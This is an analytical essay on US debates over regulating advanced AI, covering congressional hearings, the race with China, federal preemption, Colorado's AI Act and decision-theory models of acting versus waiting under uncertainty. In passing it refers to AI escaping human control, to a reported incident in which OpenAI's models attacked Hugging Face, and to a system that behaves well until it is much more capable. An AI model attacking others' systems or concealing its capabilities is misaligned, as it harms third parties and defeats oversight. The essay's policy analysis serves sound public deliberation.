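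The history of biological weapons gives some support to both sides. President Richard Nixon gave up the American offensive programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and within three years countries had agreed on a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. The treaty had no inspection system, and a ban on superintelligence would need one that could find large training runs in countries that wanted to hide them. Nixon's advisers also thought biological weapons had little military value, so the United States lost little by giving them up. Many legislators think the opposite about advanced AI, and the race with China is one of their main reasons for opposing any restrictions on it.

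## Holding back from regulation

Many legislators who oppose new AI rules agree with Sanders and Casar that nobody knows what advanced AI will do, and conclude that Congress should not restrict a technology it does not yet understand. Some worry that regulation would let China take the lead, and others that it would prevent more benefit than harm. Some think early laws target the wrong problems, or that fifty different state laws burden companies more than they protect people. Speakers often combine these arguments, but each depends on different facts, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

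Few of these legislators oppose every AI law. Ted Cruz, one of the Senate's main advocates of light regulation, led the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

### The race with China

In *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the transcript of a June 25, 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, members of both parties treated AI as a contest with China. The chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, spoke of a new Cold War. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, compared the task to the Manhattan Project and expected the first country to reach superintelligence to be the superpower of this century.

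Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, told the members that the United States could lose "if we take counsel of our fears and slow our momentum". He argued for speed while also saying that it was difficult, if not impossible, to predict how AI would develop. But he said the country could also lose by letting China take American inventions, and he thought it would be a mistake to leave everything to the free market.

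The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines that has escaped human control. He then warned that China was trying to dominate artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and can act without people. The clip gives little reason to beat China, because the machines in it obey no government, so it would hardly matter which country had built them. Krishnamoorthi drew the same conclusion. He said nobody should release such a system, American or Chinese, before knowing it was safe, and he announced a bill to require this.

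Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, distinguished two races. The United States is competing with China for commercial and military advantage, he said, while "humanity against time" is a race to keep control of superintelligence. Winning against China would not ensure that people keep control, and hurrying might make control harder. Beall wanted Congress to speed up American AI, set up a classified programme to test for loss of control, and consider narrow talks with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed close. He also said that the gap between the two countries matters more than their absolute speed. A legislator who accepts this could support some safety rules at home along with tighter controls on chip sales to China.

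Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that "safety and speed are conflicting values". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that seat belts and airbags had helped sell cars, and that his company had seen no trade-off so far. His example supports regulation more than he acknowledged, because federal rules have required seat belts in new American cars since 1968 and carmakers resisted compulsory airbags for years.

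The race argument is much stronger against some rules than others. A two-year pause could use up an American lead of less than two years. Publishing a safety framework takes staff time but does not stop a training run, so a law like California's SB 53 can hardly give China the lead. Nathaniel Moran of Texas seems to have made a similar distinction. He told the hearing that American innovators could win if government would "just get out of the way", but he also agreed with Beall that an AI system able to build its own successors would cross a red line. Thirteen months later he co-sponsored the kill switch bill with Ted Lieu.

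The argument also assumes that China will not hold back. Mahnken suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk. But China has had binding rules on public generative AI services since 2023, including security assessments, although the rules mainly concern political content. A month after the hearing, the Chinese government proposed a global body for AI at a conference in Shanghai. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, described the proposal to senators as an attempt to write the world's rules. The rules and the proposal don't show that China would slow down its most advanced work, but they make it harder to say that China has no interest in limits.

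President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on September 22, 2026, that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he compared warnings about AI safety to warnings about climate change. He also announced that American documents would call the technology "super intelligence", and Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, writes that he promised to encourage it instead of reining it in. Innocent (2026), in *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*, reports that he thinks the winner of the AI race will have a decisive global advantage.

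If the winner really gains that much, the president has strong reason to want to win and equally strong reason to ask whether the other side would accept a verified limit. A government that fears its rival will never slow down cannot learn whether that fear is justified if it refuses to discuss the matter.

### Benefits that nobody can count

Krishnamoorthi also told his colleagues about Ann Johnson, who lost her speech after a stroke and can now speak again using AI and a device that reads her brain signals. Supporters of restraint ask how many similar advances a strict law would delay. The people harmed by such a delay are even harder to identify than the victims of a diffuse harm, because no one can name the patients an uninvented treatment would have saved.

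Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, made the economic case when he opened a Senate subcommittee hearing on September 10, 2025. The hearing, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), was about the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 strategy for keeping the American lead in AI. Budd said the internet had brought years of growth, higher wages and new jobs, and he hoped AI would do the same and help the country grow its way out of debt. Democrats on the subcommittee also expected large benefits. Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin listed better storm warnings, cheaper farming and medical discoveries.

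These hopes are about as uncertain as the fears. Drug regulation shows how hard it is to measure what a rule has prevented. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress began requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. Later studies found that drug research had become less productive in Britain too, so the American law could not explain the whole fall. Economists could count new drugs before and after 1962, but legislators deciding on advanced AI have no comparable data.

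At the September hearing, Cruz promoted a bill intended to reduce this ignorance. His Sandbox Act would let a company ask for a federal regulation that stood in its way to be waived or modified for up to two years. The company would have to sign an agreement accepting responsibility for limiting risks to health and consumers. Kratsios supported the idea and cited a pilot programme from Trump's first term that let companies fly drones under relaxed rules. He said the results had given regulators the data they needed for a new rule on flights beyond the operator's sight.

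A sandbox of this type makes sense for drones or medical software, where a failure stays small and officials can see it. It would provide little evidence about whether a far more capable system would stay under control. Few federal regulations restrict the development of such systems, so there would be almost nothing to waive. The benefits argument as a whole is likewise strong against a long general pause but much weaker against a rule that applies only to a few companies and does not delay their products.

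### Rules that hit the wrong target

Kratsios told the subcommittee that AI law should be specific to each use and sector. The Food and Drug Administration needs different rules for a diagnostic tool than the Department of Transportation needs for a self-driving car, and both agencies already know their fields. He said the European Union's single law had led to "a pretty sad situation" for its innovators, though he gave no figures.

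Kratsios made a better case when John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked about the testing of AI models. He answered that the field was "certainly not advanced enough", and said people argue about what to test models for when scientists have not yet worked out how to test them reliably. Clark had said much the same to the House committee in June, after Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether high-risk AI should face compulsory outside checks. Clark thought it was "too early" and that government and industry should first design tests they trusted. If they are right, a law requiring today's tests might reward companies for passing tests that measure the wrong thing.

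Cruz added that existing law already covers a good deal, because "Conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI". That is true of fraud, but existing law gives less protection against an AI system escaping its developer's control, which may break no law until it hurts somebody.

### What happened to Colorado's AI Act

In May 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI in important decisions, and opponents of early regulation often cite it. The act covered "high-risk" systems, those that played a substantial part in decisions such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to give the businesses using their systems an explanation of them. Those businesses had to assess each system's effects, tell people when it had contributed to a decision against them, and offer an appeal.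 Governor Jared Polis signed the act with misgivings and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

They could not agree on how to improve it, so in a special session in August 2025 they postponed it to June 30, 2026. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed and replaced the act on May 14, 2026, with compliance now due on January 1, 2027. The original duties therefore never took effect.

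Supporters of restraint can fairly say that Colorado's lawmakers legislated before they knew what they wanted. The governor had doubts about the law when he signed it, and the legislature took two years to decide that the approach was wrong. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law more favorably, as a shift in attention from the technology to its results, but Kratsios and Cruz also recommend that shift.

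Colorado's case doesn't support the claim that early laws are hard to undo, since the state delayed its act once and then replaced it, all within two years. A federal statute would be harder to change, as the Toxic Substances Control Act showed, so the worry about permanence applies more to federal law than to state law.

Colorado's experience also doesn't show that the act would have done damage. The act never took effect, so nobody observed its costs or its protections, and legislators changed it because of predictions by companies and officials. Politicians who want proof of harm before they regulate AI did not ask for similar proof before rejecting a regulation. In the September hearing, Cruz also misdescribed the act. He said it made technology companies report AI users whose actions might create unequal outcomes, but it required developers and businesses to report discrimination by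 their own systems.

Colorado is also an imperfect test for laws on transformative AI, because the drafters had trouble deciding which systems and businesses to cover. A law on the few companies that train frontier models avoids that problem, but the harms it addresses are much less certain.

### Fifty sets of rules

Cruz asked Kratsios at the same hearing why state laws such as Colorado's and California's threatened innovation. Kratsios called a patchwork of state rules "anti-innovation" and said it would strengthen the largest technology companies, which have "armies of lawyers" to deal with it. Beall had made a similar point to the House committee, describing companies slowed down by 5,000 pieces of state legislation.

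Beall's number was an illustration, and states enact far fewer AI laws each year than it suggests. Kratsios's point about small companies is sound for a law like Colorado's, which would have reached many businesses that only buy AI systems. It is weak for the frontier safety laws, which apply mostly to large companies and closely resemble one another. No witness at either hearing estimated the patchwork's costs or the protection it provides, so the claim that the costs are greater remains a judgment.

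Several members of Congress defended state action on AI. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, told the House committee that Congress was only now dealing with social media, some twenty years after its invention, and that it would lose useful experiments if it stopped states from acting. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state is home to much of the music industry, said states had stepped in to protect creative work because Congress had "proven incapable" of doing so.

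The AI Action Plan proposed to keep federal AI money from states with burdensome AI rules while respecting "prudent" state laws. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked who would decide which laws were prudent, and Kratsios left that to the heads of the agencies. Peters then asked for a promise that Michigan would not lose money over its laws against sexual deepfakes, and Kratsios did not give one.

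### Four attempts at preemption

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without putting a federal safety standard in their place. Senators tied the ban to federal broadband money. Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then withdrew her support. On July 1, six days after the House committee's hearing, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

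House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill later that year and gave up. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order instead. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some of their broadband money. He singled out Colorado's act for criticism.

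The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has opposed each federal move since then. Broadband Breakfast reports its position in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that a president cannot repeal a state law by order. Agencies can do slightly more, since their rules can override state law where Congress has given them that power. But a president's order can still change what states do. A legislature that expects a lawsuit or the loss of federal money may drop a bill, and Colorado replaced its act five months after the order. How much the order contributed is unclear, because the state had been trying to rewrite the act since 2024.

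In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined by two more members from each party, published a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI, so laws on chatbots and deepfakes would mostly survive.

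In exchange, the federal government would adopt the main ideas of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, including audits, public safety frameworks and whistleblower protections. The draft uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and its $500 million revenue threshold, but its penalties are much heavier, at up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that the draft does not directly cover most businesses that merely use AI, which avoids the trouble Colorado had.

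The exchange still met strong opposition. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

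Later events make Carson's objection look stronger. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, and by November California's advisers were recommending independent tests of models throughout their training. If Congress had passed the draft in June, California probably could not have enacted that recommendation until the three years ran out. The draft would also preempt state law in the area where the patchwork argument is weakest. The better reason for federal rules on frontier models is that the federal government has intelligence agencies and weapons experts that states lack.

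House members introduced a separate bill on July 23 that takes its audits and transparency reports from the draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws.

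Supporters of preemption have therefore had to offer stronger safety measures each time. In 2025 they offered no safety rules. In June 2026 they offered audits, and three months later they added a power to block releases. A senator who wants one light national standard may now have to accept a heavier one than any state has passed. Congress may also pass nothing. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterm elections, even if the elections make a federal standard more likely.

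### Waiting is also a decision

Amy Klobuchar, Cruz's partner on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, told the Senate subcommittee that the columnist David Brooks had called it "literally unknowable whether this technology is leading us to heaven or hell". She took this as a reason for guardrails. Her point applies to everyone who cites uncertainty as a reason to leave the law alone, because existing law also determines who bears the risk. When a company releases a dangerous model under current law, it exposes people to a risk they never agreed to.

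Defenders of restraint can reply that courts, consumer law and sector regulators still operate while Congress waits, and that Congress can act once it knows more. This is a good answer for familiar harms, but for the most advanced systems it depends on how much time Congress has. Clark told the House committee that he expected "truly transformative technology" by the end of 2026.

Companies' voluntary commitments are supposed to stand in for regulation while legislators wait, but a company can drop them whenever they become inconvenient. In June 2025, Clark wanted trusted tests within a year, so that Congress could then consider whether voluntary testing was enough. Early in June 2026, the president ordered federal reviews of new frontier models, but made them voluntary too. The industry's safety accord of September 2026 is the latest such promise.

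Companies can revise voluntary commitments faster than Congress can revise a statute, and a later law can adopt the ones that work. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for deceiving customers if the company breaks a clear public promise, though this gives companies a reason to promise less, as SB 53 also does.

Beall and Clark argued that early rules could prevent excessive ones later, which should appeal to people who dislike regulation. Beall blamed a laissez-faire approach to nuclear power for an accident that led to an excessive reaction and deprived the country of a source of energy. Clark feared that an AI accident in a legal vacuum would bring "really extreme overregulation". Beall's account simplifies the nuclear history, since a federal agency had licensed commercial reactors for two decades before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and orders for new ones had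 already collapsed. But the accident did bring stricter rules, so a legislator who fears panic after an AI disaster has a reason to pass moderate rules beforehand.

Restraint would be easier to defend if its supporters said when it should end. Cruz's waivers would last up to two years and the Obernolte–Trahan preemption three, but the senators and representatives who argued for waiting in 2025 set no date for reconsidering. The closest thing to a date in either hearing was Clark's "within a year."

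## Does uncertainty favour waiting or acting?

Supporters and opponents of early AI laws both cite uncertainty, and decision theory does not automatically favour either position. Much depends on which decision rule a legislature uses, which outcomes it counts, and how likely it is to get a warning in time. A hypothetical example shows how each of these can change a vote.

### One bill under several decision rules

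Suppose a legislature can pass a safety rule that costs 1 now, in billions of dollars or any other agreed unit. If the hazard is real, it will cause a loss of 200, which the rule will halve. If the hazard is not real, the rule achieves nothing.

| | Hazard is real | Hazard is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the rule | 1 + 100 = 101 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 200 | 0 |

The standard method is to weight each cost by its probability and choose the option with the lower expected cost. If p is the chance that the hazard is real, passing the rule costs 1 + 100p on average and doing nothing costs 200p. Passing the rule has the lower expected cost when p is above 1%. An expert who puts p at 0.1% should advise voting against the rule, and one who puts it at 10% should advise voting for it, even if they agree about everything else. The estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was below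 1% for 2030 and above 1% for 2050, so it could support either vote depending on the date.

The 1% threshold also depends on how well the rule works. If it prevented only a tenth of the loss, it would save 20 instead of 100, and p would have to be above 5%. A legislator who is sure of the danger can still reasonably oppose a rule that would do little about it.

Members who cannot agree on p can use maximin, a rule that needs no probabilities. It picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here the worst loss is 101 for acting and 200 for doing nothing, so maximin favours acting. Gardiner's narrow version of the precautionary principle relies on this rule. But maximin would still favour acting if the safety rule cost 99, even if the hazard almost certainly did not exist. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics,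 finds that maximin is often too conservative.

Under minimax regret, a legislature chooses the option whose worst shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. If the hazard is not real, a legislature that passed the rule has wasted 1. If it is real, a legislature that did nothing has lost 200 when it could have lost 101, a regret of 99. The worst regret is 1 for acting and 99 for waiting, so the legislature should act. In a case this simple, minimax regret gives the same answer as assuming that p is 50%, so it does not avoid probabilities as completely as it seems to.

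Now suppose that the rule might also block a benefit worth 300, such as a major medical advance. The worst regret of acting rises to 301, in the case where the hazard was never real and the benefit was. The worst regret of waiting is still 99, so minimising the worst regret now favours waiting, even though nobody has learned anything about the hazard. Under expected cost, the lost benefit would count in proportion to its probability. With p at 5%, acting would still have the lower expected cost unless the chance of blocking the benefit were above about 1.3%.

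Under minimax regret, the argument is therefore about which outcomes to consider rather than how likely each one is. Climate researchers can settle much of that with models. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) identifies the best policy for each of 100 versions of a climate-economic model, then selects the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best policy for a given version. This approach favoured faster cuts in emissions. Legislators debating AI have no comparable set of models, so one side can include human extinction among the outcomes and the other can include a cure for cancer.

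### Waiting for a warning

In the example so far, the legislature votes only once, but a real legislature can vote again next year. Let q be the chance that a real hazard gives a usable warning and that the legislature then passes the same rule in time. Waiting costs nothing if the hazard is not real. If it is real, waiting costs 101 if the rule passes in time and 200 if it doesn't, which averages 200 − 99q. Acting now costs 1 + 100p on average, so waiting is cheaper when p(100 − 99q) is below 1.

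| Chance that the hazard is real (p) | Chance of a usable warning (q) needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | None |
| 2% | Above 0.51 |
| 5% | Above 0.81 |
| 10% | Above 0.91 |
| 25% | Above 0.97 |

Two experts who both put the chance of serious harm from AI (p) at 5% should vote differently if one thinks the chance of a warning (q) is 90% and the other thinks it is 50%. The expected loss from waiting would be about 5.5 on the first view and 7.5 on the second, against 6 for acting now. Someone very worried about AI could also reasonably wait if a warning were nearly certain. Debates about AI law usually concentrate on p, but much of the disagreement may be about q.

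People's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe and the chance of stopping it in time are probably linked. The experts in Field's survey who saw AI as a controllable tool probably think that a catastrophe is unlikely and that there would be time to stop it, and both beliefs strengthen the case for waiting.

### Option value and what cannot be undone

In the example, a 90% chance of a usable warning reduces the expected cost of waiting from 10 to about 5.5 when p is 5%. Economists call this kind of gain option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. The OECD uses the narrower term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

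The idea that uncertainty can favour waiting goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and to Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. A government deciding whether to flood a valley for a dam can still build later if it waits, but it cannot get the valley back once it builds. If it expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, it should therefore require a larger expected gain before building. Planners who replace each uncertain value with its average will make irreversible choices too often.

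Supporters of early AI laws think that releasing a dangerous system is irreversible, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded or bring back anyone it kills. Opponents think the same of a strict law, because engineers and investment may move abroad and never return. Both sides are correctly applying the theory that uncertainty can favour delaying choices that cannot be undone. The OECD likewise notes that both the benefits and the costs of a policy may be irreversible. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares the argument for preserving natural areas with later work by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who found that companies should often delay irreversible investments while they can still learn.

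The losses may still differ in how permanent they are. A country can rebuild an industry, though at great expense, and a legislature can replace a law, as Colorado did with its AI act before the act took effect. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) models a government that learns about the costs of pollution while it decides whether to cut emissions. If the pollutant fades slowly, the government should act on less confidence that the damage will grow. Extinction would be permanent, which supports early action against that particular risk. The argument is weaker for harms that a later legislature could repair, and it does not answer the concern that patients would die while a treatment was delayed.

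The original result is most reliable for all-or-nothing choices like the dam. Later economists found that it often fails when a government can choose how much to do. Many AI rules allow that choice, because a legislature can set a threshold higher or lower or require more or less testing.

### Extreme outcomes

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that unlikely but extreme outcomes can dominate a calculation of expected cost. Suppose a loss of 200 has a 1% chance, a loss of 2,000 has a 0.2% chance, and a loss of 20,000 has a 0.04% chance. Each loss is ten times as large as the one before but one-fifth as likely. They add 2, 4 and 8 to the expected cost, and if the pattern continues, the total grows without limit, so almost any price for prevention would seem worth paying. Weitzman thought that ignorance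 can create this pattern, because a few observations cannot rule out very bad outcomes.

If he was right, deep uncertainty would favour acting. But the economist William Nordhaus replied that the result depends on special assumptions, including that people would give up almost everything to avoid a minute chance of ruin, which they don't do in practice. The argument also gives great power to whoever can imagine the worst scenario. *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses the term "red line event" for an event whose expected cost would lead a regulator to prohibit or delay AI. It considers what would happen if the regulator greatly overestimated the event's probability or severity. A ban might also lead to extreme outcomes, such as a reckless government building the technology first.

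Despite these objections, legislators can draw a more modest lesson from Weitzman. If most of the expected harm from AI comes from extreme cases, an estimate of the typical harm is of little use to them, so they should ask witnesses about the extreme cases separately.

### How fast to adopt a dangerous technology

Legislators can also choose how fast AI is adopted, rather than simply whether to allow it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that makes output grow faster. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some sectors will be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In the model, the best plan is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and speed up adoption as confidence grows.

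The model's numerical example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, with an average wait of 20 years if it is. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the model's formula for updating beliefs would lower the 20% to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

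In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more productive technology should spread more slowly, but only when the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when misused, so faster growth also makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so the loss from a short delay is relatively small. When potential damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

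Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes, or a "regulatory sandbox" that lets low-risk sectors use the technology but keeps it out of high-risk ones until a disaster seems unlikely. Senator Cruz's proposed sandbox would do almost the opposite by waiving existing rules for companies that ask.

The model assumes that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024) disputes this. If regulators learn about harms by watching people use AI, faster adoption reveals problems sooner, and faster adoption is safer still if people can stop using the technology. Gans seems right about hiring tools and customer-service chatbots. But if a system might escape human control, using it to learn about its risks could itself cause a disaster.

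In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning from use with learning from the passage of time. They favour a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, and the regulator tightens or relaxes it as evidence arrives. They prove that such a cap gives the best worst-case guarantee even when the company knows more than the regulator and cares less about the harm. The regulator would also have no reason to abandon the cap later.

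Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development was premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling them. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. They do not settle where the limit should be or who should set it, which are the two points legislators disagree on most.

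Slowing down helps most if someone uses the extra time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay AI by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot overtake. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough. In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge has to cut the final system's risk by a factor of about 57, and each halving of the risk takes 2.9 months when a laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety.

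One plan in the model starts with safety research alone, then follows the usual path of development with the computing power that has grown in the meantime. Under this plan, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan takes the main inputs, including the 75%, from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the figures illustrate the trade-off rather than predict it. Nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes, and if it removes very little, a pause would mostly just delay development.

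### Policies that work tolerably well in many futures

Robust decision making, the method that Lempert and his colleagues developed at RAND, does not require agreement on a forecast. Lempert and Popper describe the aim as finding near-term actions that do a reasonable job compared with the alternatives, whatever future comes to pass. Analysts test a proposed policy by running a computer model thousands or even millions of times with different assumptions. They look for the conditions in which the policy fails, revise it, and test it again. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that advice built on predictions can undermine trust when everyone is sure to be surprised.

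In the worked example, suppose that an incident-reporting law costs 0.1 and raises q by 0.1. If the hazard is not real, the legislature loses only 0.1. If p is 5%, the law reduces the expected cost of waiting by about 0.5. A member who is worried about the hazard could vote for the law as a precaution, and a member who doubts the hazard could vote for it because it costs little and offers some protection if they are wrong.

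Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts about artificial general intelligence to decide which futures to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for an attack without agreeing on its probability. Technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if transformative AI arrives soon, so governments should state that assumption and review it as evidence comes in.

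They also think that different policies should respond to different evidence. Security rules should respond to what a model can do in tests, because a system that helps design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait until job losses appear, but governments need to set up the programmes beforehand. Good times to reconsider policy would include when AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own, or automates more than half of AI research.

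Sarma and colleagues take seriously the argument that under-preparing would do more harm than over-preparing, but they warn that it can justify almost any precaution. Its supporters can always point to a possible catastrophe, while nobody can count the inventions that a bad rule prevented. The warning is fair, but preferring robust policies also tends to favour modest measures, which do tolerably well in most futures and may do very badly if the catastrophe happens. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines.

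Robust decision making also needs a model that can generate possible futures. Water managers have good models of rivers, but most AI scenarios are still "much more illustrative than comprehensive", according to *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*. Running a poor model many times does not reveal what it leaves out.

### Asking experts more than one number

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends changing what legislators ask. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, and Lohn thinks this single number mixes up randomness and ignorance. If someone has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, the evidence supports only a one-in-six belief in rolling a star. But the plausibility of a star is four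 in six, because the three hidden faces might all have stars. Estimating from the visible faces alone gives a probability of one in three.

An expert who puts the chance of extinction at 25% could mean very different things. The expert might have strong evidence on both sides, with a quarter of it pointing to extinction, or almost no evidence, with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. Lohn cites a study in which the estimates of worried and sceptical groups differed by a factor of 250, and shows that both groups could mathematically have the same belief in catastrophe. They would then disagree about the evidence against it and how much remains unknown.

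Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is that an outcome will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. At a hearing, the answers would help senators distinguish a witness who has reasons to think AI is safe from one who has merely seen no proof of danger.

A legislator still has to choose which number to use, though. In the worked example, a legislator who used the belief of 0.1% would vote no, and one who used the plausibility of 99.7% would vote yes. Lohn suggests that the high plausibility of AI risks may motivate stronger action, but plausibility also rises when experts know less, and a legislator might not want to support a ban because of ignorance alone. Lohn accepts that methods for combining experts' answers can give strange results and that experts have had more practice at estimating probabilities.

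### What legislatures actually use

Legislatures rarely use these methods explicitly. The Congressional Budget Office estimates how a bill would affect the federal budget, usually over ten years, and what it would cost businesses and states to comply. Its report on the invented safety rule would show the cost of 1 but generally leave out the chance of avoiding a loss of 200. American agencies compare costs and benefits when they write major rules, but they can write those rules only after Congress has given them the power.

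The European Commission publishes an impact assessment with its major proposals. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, notes that the assessment for the AI Act listed six problems, only one of which concerned benefits that Europe might miss. The assessment treated that problem narrowly, as a matter of competitiveness. The worked example shows that omitting a single benefit can reverse the answer. Fourie thinks structured public deliberation suits AI better than technical calculation. A legislature could combine the two by debating in public which outcomes to count and then having its staff do the calculation.

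Public bodies have used robust decision making where good models exist. Lempert describes testing the Sacramento region's transport plan against many possible futures to find where it would fail. In 2012 the Louisiana legislature approved a 50-year coastal plan that RAND analysts had helped prepare by comparing projects under different assumptions about rising seas and sinking land. In both cases officials were choosing among roads or levees whose effects engineers could estimate.

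Sarma and colleagues say that officials have long underused forecasts, partly because a forecast seldom shows how a decision would change the outcome. They recommend conditional questions, such as how the chance of a serious incident would change if Congress required outside testing. Some members of Congress already use parts of this reasoning informally. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme would let Congress revisit its decision, because it would produce evidence and then end unless Congress renewed it.

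### Evidence on the chance of a warning

Better evidence on q could move votes even if experts never agree on p. In practice, q is the chance that the hazard first appears in a milder form, someone notices and tells officials, the legislature acts before the harm, and the rule still works by then. If each step has a 90% chance, q is only about 0.66. At 95% each, q is about 0.81, which is barely enough to justify waiting when p is 5%.

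Sarma and colleagues describe two views of the first step. One group of experts expects AI to speed up AI research slightly, then moderately, then greatly, with visible effects at each stage. Another expects the acceleration to happen inside laboratories before outsiders see much of it. The Hugging Face attack supports the view that milder failures come first. We can infer less from it about a system that behaves well until it is much more capable.

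The second step is less reassuring, because OpenAI was slow to recognise its own models' part in that attack and California's reporting law did not cover it. Outsiders also depend on laboratories for the best measure of acceleration, which is the share of AI research that AI does. METR could make its November estimate only because Anthropic gave it access to internal data.

Past experience gives little reason for confidence in the third step. AI systems have passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remote, and Sarma and colleagues observe that policy did not change dramatically after any of them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act took more than nineteen months despite wide support. Gan reports an AI Futures Project estimate that, at full speed, AI would take about eighteen months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at nearly everything. If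 that is right, even an uncontroversial bill prompted by the automation of software engineering could become law only after AI had surpassed those experts.

Researchers could improve estimates of q by checking whether safety tests predicted later incidents and by recording how long companies take to notice and report failures. Legislators control much of the third step. A trigger rule would remove most of the delay between a warning and a law, because the legislature would already have voted.

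## What climate and biotechnology laws show

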